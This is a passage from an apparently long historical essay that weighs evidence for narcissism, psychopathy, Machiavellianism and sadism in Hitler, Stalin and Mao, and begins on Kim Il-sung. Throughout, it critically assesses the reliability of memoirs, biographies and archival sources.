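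Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, gives smaller examples of Hitler's self-admiration in *Inside the Third Reich* (1970). In Speer's account, Hitler sketched the bunkers for the Atlantic coast himself, usually at night, and often remarked that they were ideal for a frontline soldier. The Allies got past them within two weeks of landing. When Hitler learned that the head of the army's signals had joined the July 1944 plot to kill him, he announced that treason explained all his failures in Russia and called this his justification before history. Speer thought that Hitler was in a sense "worshiping himself".

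Some of this confidence was for show. Speer also writes that Hitler knew how many people were watching him and how much it would discourage them if he lost his composure. Any commander losing a war has the same reason to look confident. But that August Hitler told the party's regional leaders that if Germany lost, it had been too weak and was fit only for doom. He would hardly have said this if he were only keeping up morale, and it shows that he was ready to blame the whole nation for a defeat before he would blame himself.

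Psychopathy is harder to judge, though Hitler was clearly callous towards people he considered enemies or burdens. In the autumn of 1939 he signed a note authorising doctors to kill incurably ill patients, and backdated it to the first day of the war. *Opposition Annihilated* (Hoffmann, 1970) cites a December 1942 letter from the head of the Gestapo about two women whom a court had sentenced to six and ten years in prison for their part in a resistance group. Hitler had refused to confirm the sentences and wanted different judges to retry the case. The new judges sentenced both women to death.

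However, some evidence suggests that Hitler could become attached to people. Eduard Bloch, the Jewish doctor who treated Hitler's mother in her last illness, recalled in 1941 that he had never seen anyone so overcome by grief as her 18-year-old son. Christa Schroeder, one of Hitler's secretaries, knew him as a considerate employer. *He Was My Chief* (Schroeder, 2009) includes letters she wrote from his headquarters in 1941 and 1942, which describe him having coffee with the secretaries every afternoon and praising whoever ate the most cake. When his staff said they had no tent for the women at the next headquarters, he was indignant and insisted on a coach for them. He also talked of retiring to Linz, where Schroeder and another long-serving secretary would take down his memoirs.

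Schroeder liked Hitler and shared many of his opinions, but her letters also allow a less flattering view of him. She was bored and often miserable at headquarters, and once tried to persuade him that he needed only one secretary, so that she could do something useful in a hospital or an arms factory. He cut her off before she could make her point. He may have been fond of his secretaries, or he may just have wanted the same audience every night.

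Hitler's two leading biographers disagree about how much of a private life he had. Kershaw sees almost nothing outside politics. Volker Ullrich's *Hitler: Ascent* (2013) argues that Hitler hid his relationships because he wanted Germans to see a leader who had given up private life for them. If Kershaw is right, Hitler's shallow emotional life fits psychopathy fairly well. On Ullrich's account, Hitler had more ordinary feelings but was also a better liar, which would make him less psychopathic and more Machiavellian.

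Hitler also held the same beliefs about Jews for 25 years. In a letter of September 1919 he wrote that the final aim had to be the removal of the Jews altogether, and in the political testament he dictated the day before his death he still blamed them for the war. Someone who lives from one impulse to the next isn't usually so consistent, but this counts only against the impulsive, drifting side of psychopathy. A fanatic can also be callous, and callousness may make a murderous doctrine easier to live with. Conviction offers another explanation for the cruelty, though, because many people who believed that the Jews were destroying Germany took part in killing them and were still capable of pity at home.

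Hitler's self-control was uneven. Speer admired his steady nerves in the summer of 1944, when three fronts were collapsing. After the July plot, he had fits of rage in which he promised to exterminate every conspirator and added the names of people who had merely opposed him once, such as the former economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, whose arrest he ordered. Then he would calm down. When Speer spoke up for two ordnance officers whom Hitler had arrested on very weak grounds, Hitler released them on condition that they left the ordnance office. A checklist rater would probably score Hitler high on grandiosity, deceit and lack of remorse, and much lower on impulsiveness.

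The best evidence of Machiavellianism in Hitler is a speech he meant to keep secret, which survives in a recording. In November 1938, about six weeks after he had publicly called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, he told a closed meeting of German newspapermen that circumstances had for years forced him to talk about peace, and that they now had to prepare the public for the use of force.

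Field Marshal Rommel's death is another example. Rommel was the most popular of Hitler's generals, and the investigators had linked him to the July plot. Hoffmann describes how Hitler sent two generals to his house in October 1944 to offer him a choice between taking poison and having a state funeral, or standing trial, with unpleasant consequences for his family. Rommel took the poison, a doctor certified an embolism, and the regime held the funeral.

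Plenty of statesmen who aren't especially Machiavellian deceive foreign governments, and Hitler often took little interest in managing the people around him. In September 1944 Speer gave him a long letter complaining that party officials were interfering in arms production. Hitler looked through it without a word and had an adjutant take it to Martin Bormann, one of the men Speer was complaining about. Speer thought Hitler had simply grown tired of such disputes. Kershaw similarly attributes much of the muddle in the Nazi government to Hitler's dislike of routine work and of taking sides, where other historians had seen a deliberate policy of divide and rule. So there is strong evidence of Hitler's deceit, but less evidence of the patient handling of colleagues at which Stalin excelled.

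### Did Hitler watch the executions?

The best-known evidence that Hitler was a sadist is the story that he repeatedly watched a film of the July plotters being hanged. On 8 August 1944 executioners at Plötzensee prison in Berlin hanged the first eight men condemned for the plot, and a cameraman probably filmed them dying. Althaus and Baumann cite the film as evidence of "personal sadism", and quote Speer as saying that Hitler loved it and had it shown over and over. They took the quotation from John Toland's 1976 biography of Hitler. So the whole story depends on Speer, who had already told *Playboy* in June 1971 that Hitler watched the film repeatedly.

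Speer's own memoir, published before the interview, contains no such scene. He writes that on a visit to headquarters that August he picked up a photograph from a heap on Hitler's map table and saw a hanged man in convict's clothes. An SS officer told him it was Field Marshal Witzleben and asked whether he would like to see the others. That evening the headquarters cinema showed the film. Speer made an excuse about work and stayed away, but he saw people going in, mostly junior SS men and civilians. He doesn't mention Hitler among them. It is hard to see how Speer could have known how often Hitler watched the film unless someone told him.

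TracesOfWar's *Execution of the conspirators of July 20, 1944* reports that many of Hitler's other associates denied he had seen the film of the executions. One was Nicolaus von Below, his air force adjutant, who was with him almost constantly. Below said that Hitler hardly looked even at the photographs, just as he avoided pictures of ruined cities. Below had served Hitler loyally and might have wanted to protect his memory, but he had no obvious grudge against Speer, who calls him a friend and had picked him to carry messages to Hitler. Heinz Linge, Hitler's valet, said that Hitler followed the proceedings through films, photographs and transcripts. This may support Speer's account, or Linge may have meant film of the trial, which cameramen also recorded.

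Hoffmann writes that the cameras were there so that Hitler could see how his enemies had died, and that the film went straight to his headquarters, where anyone who wanted to could watch it. He doesn't claim that Hitler watched it. Hoffmann also says that the photographs lay on the map table until at least 18 August, the date Speer gives for his visit, so this detail may come from Speer too. Kershaw concluded that the witnesses contradict one another and that it remains unclear whether Hitler saw the film.

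Speer was not a reliable witness about the regime. DW's *Albert Speer and the myth of 'the good Nazi'* describes how long the public believed his claims of innocence. Toland himself had caught him in a far more serious lie. A press article in the CIA's *Hitler, Adolf Medical Assessment (DI File)* lists Speer's knowledge of the Final Solution, which he had denied, among the discoveries in Toland's book. The film story also suited Speer because it made Hitler look depraved and made Speer look decent for being unable to watch.

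Some of the details that make the executions sound sadistic are doubtful too. Althaus and Baumann say that the men hung from piano wire, and other versions add meat hooks, nakedness and a 20-minute struggle. TracesOfWar reports that a member of the prison staff remembered short, thin cords, and that the prison had fitted the hooks in 1942, well before the plot. Heinz Sasse, who filmed the hangings, said that death came quickly. Hoffmann, however, says that the men were naked, and considers it credible that there was an order to prolong the first executions. The 20 minutes may come from a misunderstanding, since Hoffmann notes that prison rules around the world forbid taking down a hanged man before 20 minutes have passed.

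The film story should therefore count for very little. Hitler did choose hanging, which soldiers considered degrading, and Linge remembered that Hitler wanted the men to hang like slaughtered cattle. That shows a wish for revenge on people who had tried to blow him up, and many people who aren't sadists would have felt the same. An order for a slow death would be stronger evidence of sadism, because a slow death inside a prison would frighten hardly anyone outside it, but whether he gave that order is disputed.

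Little else suggests that Hitler enjoyed other people's pain. He never visited a concentration camp, and he is said to have kept his train's curtains closed when it passed through bombed cities. He may have been squeamish, and a squeamish man can still enjoy the thought of suffering. But Speer twice describes him as triumphant in the weeks after the plot, and both times he was pleased to have been right. The first time, he thought he had finally found the traitors who were losing him the war. The second time, an examination showed that Field Marshal Kluge, whom he suspected of treason, had died of poison, not a heart attack.

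In *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973), the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made Stalin a textbook case of sadism but treated Hitler mainly as a "necrophile", a man with a passion for turning living things into dead ones. In the first days of the invasion of Russia, Schroeder heard Hitler say, as he pointed to Moscow on a map, that the city would be razed to the ground. The remark would suit Fromm's theory, but Hitler also thought that destroying Moscow would help him win, so it fits a war of conquest and extermination just as well.

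### Stalin

According to Speer, Hitler said a few days after the July 1944 attempt on his life that Stalin had taken a decisive step towards fighting the war successfully when he put Marshal Tukhachevsky on trial and got rid of the old general staff. Hitler admired the purge as policy, but Stalin's biographers still disagree about whether Stalin carried it out for political reasons or to satisfy some need of his own.

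Robert Tucker, who worked at the American embassy in Moscow and later wrote a biography of Stalin, believed that Stalin's personality cult satisfied his need for glory. Tucker knew the work of Karen Horney, a psychoanalyst who described neurotic people who form an idealised picture of themselves and try to live up to it. In 1951 he began to wonder whether the genius he read about in the Soviet press every day was Stalin's idealised self. If so, the state was promoting Stalin's neurotic picture of himself. In his later books, Tucker argued that Stalin needed other people to confirm this picture, and hated the old Bolsheviks who remembered him as less than Lenin's equal. According to the Colombo Telegraph, the political psychologist Betty Glad similarly thought in 2002 that Stalin had a basic inferiority complex.

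Tucker's inference from newspapers is bold, since a party that needs a figurehead can build a cult around a modest man. Better evidence came out in 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, described to a party congress how Stalin had added praise of himself, in his own handwriting, to the proofs of his official biography. The additions included a sentence denying that he had any vanity. Khrushchev wanted to discredit Stalin, but he was quoting from a document.

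Other documents show Stalin rejecting praise. In 1938 he told a children's publisher not to issue a book of stories about his childhood, and advised burning it, saying it would encourage a cult of personalities. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted a reputation for modesty as well as the cult. His claim to greatness is well documented, but it is harder to tell whether he needed admiration, as Hitler seems to have done.

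The case that Stalin was psychopathic starts with how he treated people he knew. Simon Sebag Montefiore, in a passage reproduced in *El labrador y la serpiente* (2021), calls him emotionally stunted and without empathy, though with very sensitive antennae. Gregory, in *The Four Faces of Stalin*, writes that he had no close friends, only political associates bound to him by fear. Gregory also quotes a former secretary of Stalin's, who said his one passion was the lust for power. The secretary had worked closely with Stalin, but he defected to the West in the 1920s, before the worst of the killing, and defectors often told their hosts what those hosts wanted to hear.

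Documents are more useful here. The Russian human rights organisation Memorial has published 383 lists that the secret police sent to Stalin and a few colleagues during the Terror. They name some 44,000 people and give a proposed sentence for each, in most cases death. Stalin signed the great majority of the lists. Family ties gave little protection. Alexander Svanidze, the brother of Stalin's first wife and a friend of his for decades, was imprisoned in 1937 and shot in 1941.

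Yet Stalin could grieve. The Colombo Telegraph describes him as devastated when his first wife, Ekaterina, died of typhus, and emotionally numb afterwards. Accounts agree that his second wife's suicide in 1932 also hit him very hard. Some of what he felt in 1932 may have been anger at being abandoned, and grief doesn't rule out psychopathic traits, but it does suggest he had some attachments. He also wasn't impulsive. Gregory mentions his incredible patience, which is a poor fit for the kind of psychopath whose impulsiveness spoils his own plans.

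Stalin's patience fits Machiavellianism much better, and the evidence for that trait is about as good as it could be for a man nobody tested. In the 1920s he joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. In July 1928 Bukharin told Kamenev, who wrote it down, that Stalin changed his theories according to whom he wanted to get rid of. Soon after beating the left, Stalin took up much of the policy for which he had condemned it, and he later had nearly all of these men killed after staged trials. This makes it harder to explain the broken alliances by real disagreements about the peasants and the economy, though Stalin did care about those questions.

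### Fromm's case for sadism

Fromm made the fullest argument that Stalin was a sadist. Davis (1976) explains in a review that Fromm distinguished defensive aggression, which humans share with animals, from a "malignant" kind that only humans have and indulge for the satisfaction it gives them. Fromm considered sadism a form of malignant aggression. He widened the term to include nonsexual cruelty, both mental and physical, and used Stalin as his example.

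Most of Fromm's stories about Stalin came from the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev. In the cruellest, Stalin reassured men or their families shortly before the men were arrested. In 1937 he rang the wife of Alexander Serebrovsky, a deputy commissar, and said he had heard that she was going about on foot and that people might get the wrong idea. He offered her a car, which arrived from the Kremlin garage the next morning. Two days later the police took her husband from his hospital bed. The writer Yuri Steklov, worried by the arrests around him, asked Stalin for a meeting. Stalin told him that the party knew and trusted him, and the police came for him that evening. Fromm thought that Stalin enjoyed knowing what would happen to these men while they thanked him for his kindness.

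Fromm's other main example is the arrest of the wives of Stalin's colleagues. Mikhail Kalinin was the Soviet head of state while his wife was in a labour camp. Alexander Poskrebyshev went on running Stalin's office after the police had arrested his wife, whom they later shot. In 1949 the police arrested Polina Zhemchuzhina, the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov had abstained when the leadership voted to expel her from the party, then wrote to Stalin that abstaining had been a mistake.

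These stories show extraordinary domination. Whether they show sadism depends partly on the definition. Fromm defined nonsexual sadism as "the passion to have absolute and unrestricted control over a living being", and Robinson (1974) asked why he didn't simply call it authoritarianism. Nearly every dictator would fit Fromm's definition, but so would a shepherd who wanted complete control of his dog and never hurt it. If sadism means enjoying other people's suffering, Fromm has to show that Stalin enjoyed it. In most of his examples, he infers this only because he finds no other motive convincing.

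Stalin may have had other motives. Reassuring a man before his arrest could keep him from running away, killing himself or warning his friends. Sending a minister's wife to a camp would give him a good reason to obey, and her arrest would test whether he chose her or Stalin. Zhemchuzhina had also been friendly with Golda Meir, Israel's envoy in Moscow, at a time when Stalin was becoming very suspicious of Soviet Jews. The phone call about the car is harder to explain by these motives, because Serebrovsky was in hospital and could hardly have fled, and his wife was not a threat to anyone.

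Montefiore is undecided about Stalin's motive in a similar case. In the summer of 1936 Bukharin waited anxiously in his Kremlin apartment while Stalin put off deciding what to do with him. In the extract in *El labrador y la serpiente*, Montefiore suggests that Stalin wanted to save Bukharin for a separate trial, was still fond of him, or was toying with him out of "feline sadism". That September the leadership brought Bukharin face to face with his childhood friend Grigory Sokolnikov, whom the secret police had brought in. Such confrontations terrified the accused, but Montefiore thinks their main purpose may have been to convince the other leaders present that the accused were guilty.

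The surviving torture orders also have a practical purpose. In 1937 Stalin wrote a note saying the police should beat Józef Unszlicht, a veteran Polish communist, for failing to name Polish agents. In January 1939 he telegraphed regional party leaders that physical pressure on prisoners was a correct method and that the Central Committee had approved it. Althaus and Baumann, following Glad, also say that Stalin gave detailed torture instructions and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. Forcing relatives to watch would be better evidence of sadism, though it could also be a way of breaking a prisoner. Without a document or a named witness, the claim shouldn't carry much weight.

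The most famous testimony about Stalin's pleasure in revenge concerns a conversation in 1923, in which he supposedly said that nothing was sweeter than to choose a victim, prepare the blow, take revenge and go to bed. The story comes from Trotsky and other opponents of Stalin. Trotsky heard it from Kamenev, who had been there but had since become Stalin's enemy. Even if the words are accurate, they may have been a boast over wine, and because they describe pleasure in revenge, Stalin might have enjoyed winning without caring much whether the loser suffered.

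The defector Alexander Orlov said that at a secret police banquet in December 1936, Stalin's bodyguard Karl Pauker acted out Zinoviev begging for his life on the way to execution, and that Stalin laughed until he couldn't take any more. If the story is true, it shows nearly the same thing about Stalin that the film story was meant to show about Hitler. But Orlov was in Spain at the time, so he must have heard the story from someone else.

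Eyewitnesses described milder behaviour. Several guests at Stalin's late dinners, including Khrushchev, wrote that he made elderly ministers drink until they were ill and laughed at practical jokes played on them. He once made Khrushchev, who was stout and in his fifties, squat and kick his way through a Ukrainian folk dance. These evenings were useful to Stalin because they kept his ministers exhausted and indiscreet, but his laughter shows that he also enjoyed humiliating people.

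### Security, ideology and suspicion

Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives put less weight on what Stalin enjoyed. Oleg Khlevniuk, in the biography *Stalin*, describes the Great Terror as a highly centralised operation that began in the summer of 1937 and ended in November 1938. The police arrested about 1.6 million people and shot 700,000 of them, around 1,500 a day. Many of the victims belonged to national minorities that the leadership thought foreign powers might recruit. One operation targeted railway workers who had come home from Manchuria after the Soviet Union sold the Chinese Eastern Railway to Japan in 1935. With war approaching, Stalin wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader. The fear was wildly exaggerated, but it explains why he chose these groups. Khlevniuk also describes Stalin as cruel by temperament and without compassion.

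Stephen Kotkin reaches a similar view in the second volume of his biography of Stalin. He writes that murder was "an administrative tool" for Stalin. The Washington Times (2018) also quotes him on the circular logic of tyranny, in which a dictator who has won supreme power becomes even keener to keep it, and so starts looking for rivals in his own ranks. Kotkin also takes Stalin's Marxism seriously, because Stalin's private papers use the same language as his speeches. On this account, Stalin's power, a doctrine full of hidden enemies and his lack of scruples about killing them explain the murders without any special taste for suffering.

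Fromm and the archival historians are largely explaining different things. Stalin can't have savoured the deaths of 700,000 people, most of whom he knew only as numbers in a quota, so the mass operations are poor evidence of sadism. Fromm's stories are about a few dozen people whom Stalin knew well. Stalin could have treated the murder of strangers as an administrative task and still tormented his friends.

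Paranoia is another explanation for some of Fromm's best examples. Ray Birt (1993), in *Personality and Foreign Policy*, argued that Stalin had a paranoid personality, and Rachael Allen recommends the article for understanding the theory that his terror stemmed from paranoia. A very suspicious man can trust someone and be sure of his treachery days later. If Stalin was paranoid, some of his reassurances may have been sincere when he gave them. That would fit his long wavering over Bukharin better than the case of Steklov, who was arrested within hours.

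Allen also cites reports about the diaries of Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors at Stalin's deathbed, which suggest that a brain disease could have made Stalin more brutal and distrustful. Such a disease might help explain his behaviour in his last years, but the Great Terror came some 15 years before he died. Whether holding power made him more suspicious is a separate question.

In the table, "strong" means that documents or several independent witnesses support the trait and the rival reading doesn't explain them away.

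| Trait | Hitler | Stalin |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | **Strong.** He called himself irreplaceable before his commanders, and people close to him describe the same self-regard in private. | **Mixed.** He wrote praise into his own biography, but also blocked some flattery, and the cult was politically useful. |
| Psychopathy | **Mixed.** He was callous on a vast scale, but had some lasting attachments and one fixed ideology. | **Mixed.** The case is stronger than Hitler's because he also had friends and relatives killed, but he could grieve and was very patient. |
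| Machiavellianism | **Strong.** A recording has him admitting that his talk of peace was a deception, though he managed colleagues carelessly. | **Strong.** He used one set of allies after another and then destroyed them. |
| Sadism | **Weak.** The film story comes from Speer alone, and Hitler's adjutant contradicted it. | **Mixed.** Witnesses saw him enjoy humiliating people, but the stories of pleasure in death are hearsay and his torture orders had practical aims. |

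## What does the record show about Mao and Kim Il-sung?

Mao Zedong ruled China from 1949 until his death in 1976, and his doctor later published a long memoir about life at his court. Kim Il-sung ruled North Korea from 1948 until his death in 1994, and no comparable account from his household is known. Writers can therefore argue about Mao's personality in some detail, but much of what people say about Kim's is guesswork. Neither man was the subject of a well-known inventory study like the one of Hitler. The psychiatrist in Coolidge and Segal's study rated Kim's son, Kim Jong-il, rather than Kim himself.

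### Mao's vanity

The political scientist Lucian Pye's 1976 psychological study, *Mao Tse-tung: The Man in the Leader*, describes how Mao kept forming close ties with colleagues and then breaking them, first with his superiors and later with his subordinates, especially those strong enough to succeed him. *Unmasking the Monster*, a 1994 ChinaFile article by the journalist Jonathan Mirsky, quotes Pye's explanation, which traces the pattern to infancy, before a child can tell himself apart from other people. Pye thought Mao's joy in being worshipped barely hid his anxiety about being ignored. He also called Mao "a narcissist with a borderline personality", a label that implies unstable moods and relationships as well as vanity.

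The historian Michael Sheng went further, arguing in a 2001 book chapter that Mao had narcissistic personality disorder and that it helped lead China to disaster. In *Mao's Formative Years Revisited*, Sheng (2005) traced the problem to a conflict between insecurity and grandiosity in Mao's boyhood, which made him sometimes rebel against authority and sometimes conform. In Sheng's account, Mao became a revolutionary as much to save himself from this conflict as to save China.

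Most of what is known about Mao's childhood comes from Mao himself, who told his life story to the American journalist Edgar Snow in 1936. According to the historian Jonathan Spence in ChinaFile's *Portrait of a Monster*, a student translated Snow's draft into Chinese, Mao corrected and cut it, and the student translated the approved version back into English. In one story, Mao's father insulted him in front of guests, and the boy ran to a pond and threatened to jump in until his father backed down. A psychologist may see wounded pride in this, but Mao was also a party leader courting foreign readers and had good reason to present himself as a born rebel. Sheng's theory is also weak because it explains both defiance and obedience, so hardly anything the boy did could count against it.

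Mao's conduct in power is better evidence. In the "Dictators" chapter of *Stalin and Mao*, the historian Lucien Bianco quotes a May 1958 speech in which Mao responded to an insulting comparison with Qin Shihuang, the emperor said to have buried 460 scholars. Mao boasted that the communists had buried 46,000. The historian Frank Dikötter describes Mao as grandiose about his place in history, easily offended and slow to forget a grievance.

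In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the crash programme that had forced peasants into communes and had them making useless steel in backyard furnaces. Mao circulated the letter, threatened to break away with part of the army if his colleagues didn't follow him, and had Peng dismissed. He then relaunched the Leap, which had been slowing down. Bianco believes that two thirds of the people who died in the famine would have lived if Mao hadn't relaunched it.

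Mao may have seen Peng as a rival with Soviet backing, which would explain why he got rid of him. But he could have done that and still let the Leap wind down quietly. His decision to revive it suggests that he couldn't bear to have been wrong.

Mao's personality cult is weaker evidence than this quarrel, because he understood its political uses. He told Snow in 1965 that Khrushchev may have fallen because he had no cult of personality. A year later, Mao used his own cult to set millions of students against the party machine. In 1970 he told Snow that the cult had been overdone, though he also spoke of people's desire to be worshipped.

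### The doctor's memoir

Li Zhisui, who by his own account was Mao's doctor for 22 years, published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in 1994. He concluded that Mao was "devoid of human feeling, incapable of love, friendship, or warmth". Mirsky retells several of his stories. At the circus in Shanghai, a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt. The crowd was horrified, but Mao, sitting next to Li, went on talking and laughing. When Li told Mao that he was passing on a venereal infection to the young women he slept with, Mao replied that it didn't matter if it wasn't hurting him. Li also heard him estimate that China had 30 million class enemies and remark that the country had so many people it could spare a few.

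These anecdotes are the kind of evidence a rater would need for a psychopathy checklist, and there is nothing as good for Stalin. But Li was writing from memory. He had filled forty volumes with notes between 1954 and 1966, burned them when Red Guards began ransacking the homes of Mao's staff, and started again in 1977. He said that Mao's language was so vivid that he could remember it word for word. That might explain how he remembered Mao's best remarks, but not how he could quote a colleague telling him in 1955 to be back at half past six. Mirsky advises deep scepticism about the quotations, though he accepts the general picture.

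In 1995 three other former members of Mao's staff published a rebuttal in Hong Kong. They said that Li became Mao's doctor only in 1957, not 1954, and could not have seen everything he described. One of them was Lin Ke, a secretary of Mao's who, in the memoir, confides to Li that officials had staged the furnaces and abundant crops along the railway route for Mao. Lin Ke's rejection of the book casts doubt on Li's account. But he and his co-authors were loyal to Mao's memory and lived in China, where the authorities were furious about Li's revelations, so they weren't neutral either.

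Later writers disagree about the memoirs by Mao's doctor and secretaries, partly along political lines. Ali, in *On Mao's Contradictions*, dismisses them as gossip. Barmé (2018), in *I'm So Ronree*, recommends Li's book for its picture of Mao's court, despite "possible lapses of veracity". According to a review in The New York Review of Books, so many other memoirs have appeared that historians no longer depend on Li alone, but they should still read him.

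I trust Li more on what he saw than on what he thought Mao felt. Li writes that he never saw Mao show any emotion over the relatives Mao had lost. But Mao's second wife, his two brothers and the son who died in Korea were all dead before Li began working for him, so Li can't have seen how Mao took the news. Mirsky points out that one of Mao's poems mourns his second wife, Yang Kaihui, whom the Nationalists executed in 1930. The poem doesn't prove that he grieved for her, since he had left her behind in 1927 and was living with another woman within a year.

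Li also contradicts himself about the famine. He writes that Mao knew millions were dying and didn't care, but claims that he himself was unaware, even though Mao's secretaries had told Li what was happening and his own family was going hungry. Mirsky finds this puzzling. If Li failed to grasp what he was told, he is a poor judge of what Mao understood.

The memoir also includes some kindness. In 1961 Mao saw his third wife, He Zizhen, who had become mentally ill and whom he was supporting in Shanghai. He gave her a little hug and afterwards remarked on how old she was.

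### Mao and his rivals

Jiang Qing, Mao's last wife, told Li that no Chinese or Soviet leader could beat her husband in political struggle. The downfall of Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state and Mao's second-in-command, supports her claim. When students revolted in the summer of 1966, Liu followed the usual procedure and sent teams of officials to restore order on the campuses. According to Bianco, Liu first telegraphed Mao for orders and got no reply, then flew to Hangzhou to beg him to return and deal with the revolt himself. Mao left the matter to Liu. On 19 July Mao returned to Beijing without telling Liu, and four days later he denounced him for sabotaging the revolution. Liu offered to resign, but Mao refused because the campaign needed an enemy who was still in office.

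Bianco thinks Mao sincerely believed that Liu had strayed from the correct policy. But Mao didn't answer the telegram, which suggests that he wanted more than a change of policy.

Mao's motive in his treatment of the intellectuals is less clear. In 1957 he invited them to criticise the party, and then had about half a million of them labelled as "Rightists" and punished. In an editorial that July, he said the invitation had been an open plot to bring enemies into view. He may have been telling the truth, or he may have been surprised by how harsh the criticism was and invented the plot afterwards to avoid looking foolish.

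Mao was already using other people to do harm for him at the start of his career. In the early 1930s the Red Army in Jiangxi province, his base, tortured its own members into confessing that they belonged to an anti-communist league. The purge killed about a tenth of its soldiers and officers and perhaps a quarter of the political staff. Bianco concludes that Mao let his officers use these methods to implicate his rivals. The purge slackened after envoys from the party leadership took over from him.

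### Indifference to death

Mao's indifference to mass death is well documented, though writers have sometimes overstated it. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Dikötter quoted the record of a March 1959 meeting at which Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Anthony Garnaut reread the document and argued in 2013 that Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects, and wanted to cancel half of them so that the rest would get enough supplies.

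There is less doubt about the executions of the early 1950s. Zhou, a historian of the period, cites an archive copy of Mao's edict of 20 April 1951 on the killing quota, which was part of a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries". The usual figure was one person per thousand. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005) says he expressed "delight" when one province raised its execution rate, according to The New York Sun's *Inside Mao's Prison*. He may have been pleased that the province had met its target, without enjoying anyone's pain. Mao also told provinces to slow down when they killed more than he had planned.

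The famine killed tens of millions of people, and the party and its ideology were major causes. Mao's own role looks like wilful neglect rather than sadism. He punished the man who warned him, and his officials learned to report harvests that didn't exist. When he heard about food shortages, he stopped eating meat, which didn't help the peasants but would be odd behavior for someone who enjoyed their hunger. He also made it dangerous to tell him how people were suffering, which a sadist would presumably want to know.

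### Did Mao enjoy torture?

Althaus and Baumann write that Mao took pleasure in watching torture and in imitating what his victims went through. Their source is Chang and Halliday, who treat sadism as central to Mao's character. In their account, he enjoyed hearing about his victims' torment and humiliating old comrades. They believe he discovered this side of himself in early 1927, during a month investigating peasant uprisings in his native province, Hunan. Spence quotes their verdict that Mao found in himself a "love for bloodthirsty thuggery" and that his enjoyment "verged on sadism".

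Mao's report on that trip is the best evidence available, because he wrote it at the time and anyone can read it. He describes peasants smashing up landlords' houses, parading the landlords through the villages in tall paper hats and sometimes killing them. He answers people who found this terrible by saying "It's fine". One passage comes close to sadism. Mao tells, with evident approval, how a clever peasant association seized a member of the gentry, announced that it would crown him with a paper hat, and then sent him home to wait for another day, in such suspense that he could neither sit nor sleep in peace.

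Mao gives practical reasons for all this. He says that executing one big landlord affects a whole county, and that each area needs a short period of terror to break the gentry's power. The words "It's fine" refer to the overthrow of the landlords, which he thought no one had managed in thousands of years. Many scholars have also read the report as a sign that he was becoming more aware of rural misery. He clearly enjoyed seeing the landlords brought low, and he may have enjoyed their fear, but the report doesn't show that he liked pain for its own sake. Many other revolutionaries have been thrilled to see people they considered oppressors humiliated.

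Chang and Halliday's own explanation of Mao's public executions is also partly practical. They write that he made crowds attend and that the screams struck fear into everyone there, which describes instrumental cruelty.

Their most specific claim of sadism concerns Liu Shaoqi. They argue that Mao rejected a death sentence because he preferred Liu to die slowly, and that Mao was kept "fully informed" of Liu's sufferings. They also say that someone photographed Liu as he was dying, and imply that Mao saw the pictures. Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, examined these claims in the London Review of Books in 2005 and found that they rested on interviews with Liu's widow, who had been in prison while her husband was dying, and with an unnamed relative of Lin Biao, the man who replaced Liu.

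Chang and Halliday replied that their main source was a written work by Huang Zheng, and that each interviewee had supplied only one specific detail. Nathan answered that the notes cited only interviews for three particular assertions, and that the book never discussed how the interviews were done. He said he wasn't denying that Liu had been persecuted to death.

Other evidence about Liu's death partly fits a political motive. According to Bianco, Liu received medical care until a party congress in April 1969, because a live target was needed, and the care stopped immediately afterwards. He was left with diabetes, pneumonia and bedsores, and died that November in a Kaifeng prison where the guards didn't know who he was. After the congress, Liu's suffering no longer had any obvious use for Mao. Mao may have wanted it to continue out of hatred, or he may have lost interest and nobody dared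 to help a man he had condemned. The record doesn't show which, and even proof that Mao read reports on Liu's condition wouldn't show that he enjoyed them.

Nathan's criticism went well beyond this episode. Chang and Halliday's notes cite dozens of sources that nobody else can check, including "interviews with people who had been told". When he could locate a source, he often found that it didn't support the text. For example, Chang and Halliday write that Mao had amassed a private fortune by the early 1930s, but two of their four sources describe the hiding and distribution of the Red Army's money. Nathan also objected that they constantly report what Mao really thought or intended, which is the kind of claim a diagnosis of sadism depends on.

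The authors insisted that most of their major discoveries came from documents, and Nathan conceded that some of their findings might be true. He knew that secrecy in China forces historians to use anonymous interviews, and he had used them himself. He was no defender of Mao and had written an admiring introduction to Li's memoir.

Most specialists sided with Nathan. *Was Mao really a monster?* (2010), edited by Gregor Benton and Lin Chun, collects fourteen academic reviews of the biography, most of them sharply critical. The main exception is by the historian Arthur Waldron, who considered the biography's factual evidence overwhelmingly accurate. Barmé, another reviewer, suggested that the doubts might disappear if the authors made their full recordings and transcripts public. On the current evidence, the torture stories deserve little weight.

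Bianco holds Mao responsible for millions of deaths. But he writes that, as far as he knows, Mao never showed the sadistic traits of Stalin, who in Bianco's view enjoyed reading police reports on the last days of his former allies. Bianco admits that comparing the two personalities is the most debatable part of his argument.

### What is known about Kim Il-sung?

Althaus and Baumann include Kim Il-sung in a list of dictators who "clearly exhibited elevated malevolent traits". This is too confident for Kim, because formal assessments of him are scarce and his main biographers write mostly about his politics. Dae-Sook Suh published *Kim Il Sung: The North Korean Leader* in 1988, when communist countries' archives were still closed. Andrei Lankov, a Russian historian who had studied in Pyongyang, later used Soviet embassy papers for *Crisis in North Korea* (2005), and Balázs Szalontai used Hungarian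 ones. Fyodor Tertitskiy's *Accidental Tyrant* (2025) is the most recent full biography.

These historians first had to correct lies that both Koreas told about Kim's early life. Kim fought in Manchuria in guerrilla units under the Chinese Communist Party, escaped to the Soviet Union, and was a captain in the Soviet army when Japan surrendered. North Korean textbooks instead say that he founded his own army as a young man and liberated Korea from Japan. South Korean propaganda claimed for decades that he was an impostor who had stolen the name of a famous guerrilla. Suh showed that Kim had been a real guerrilla commander, though much less important than North Korea claims.

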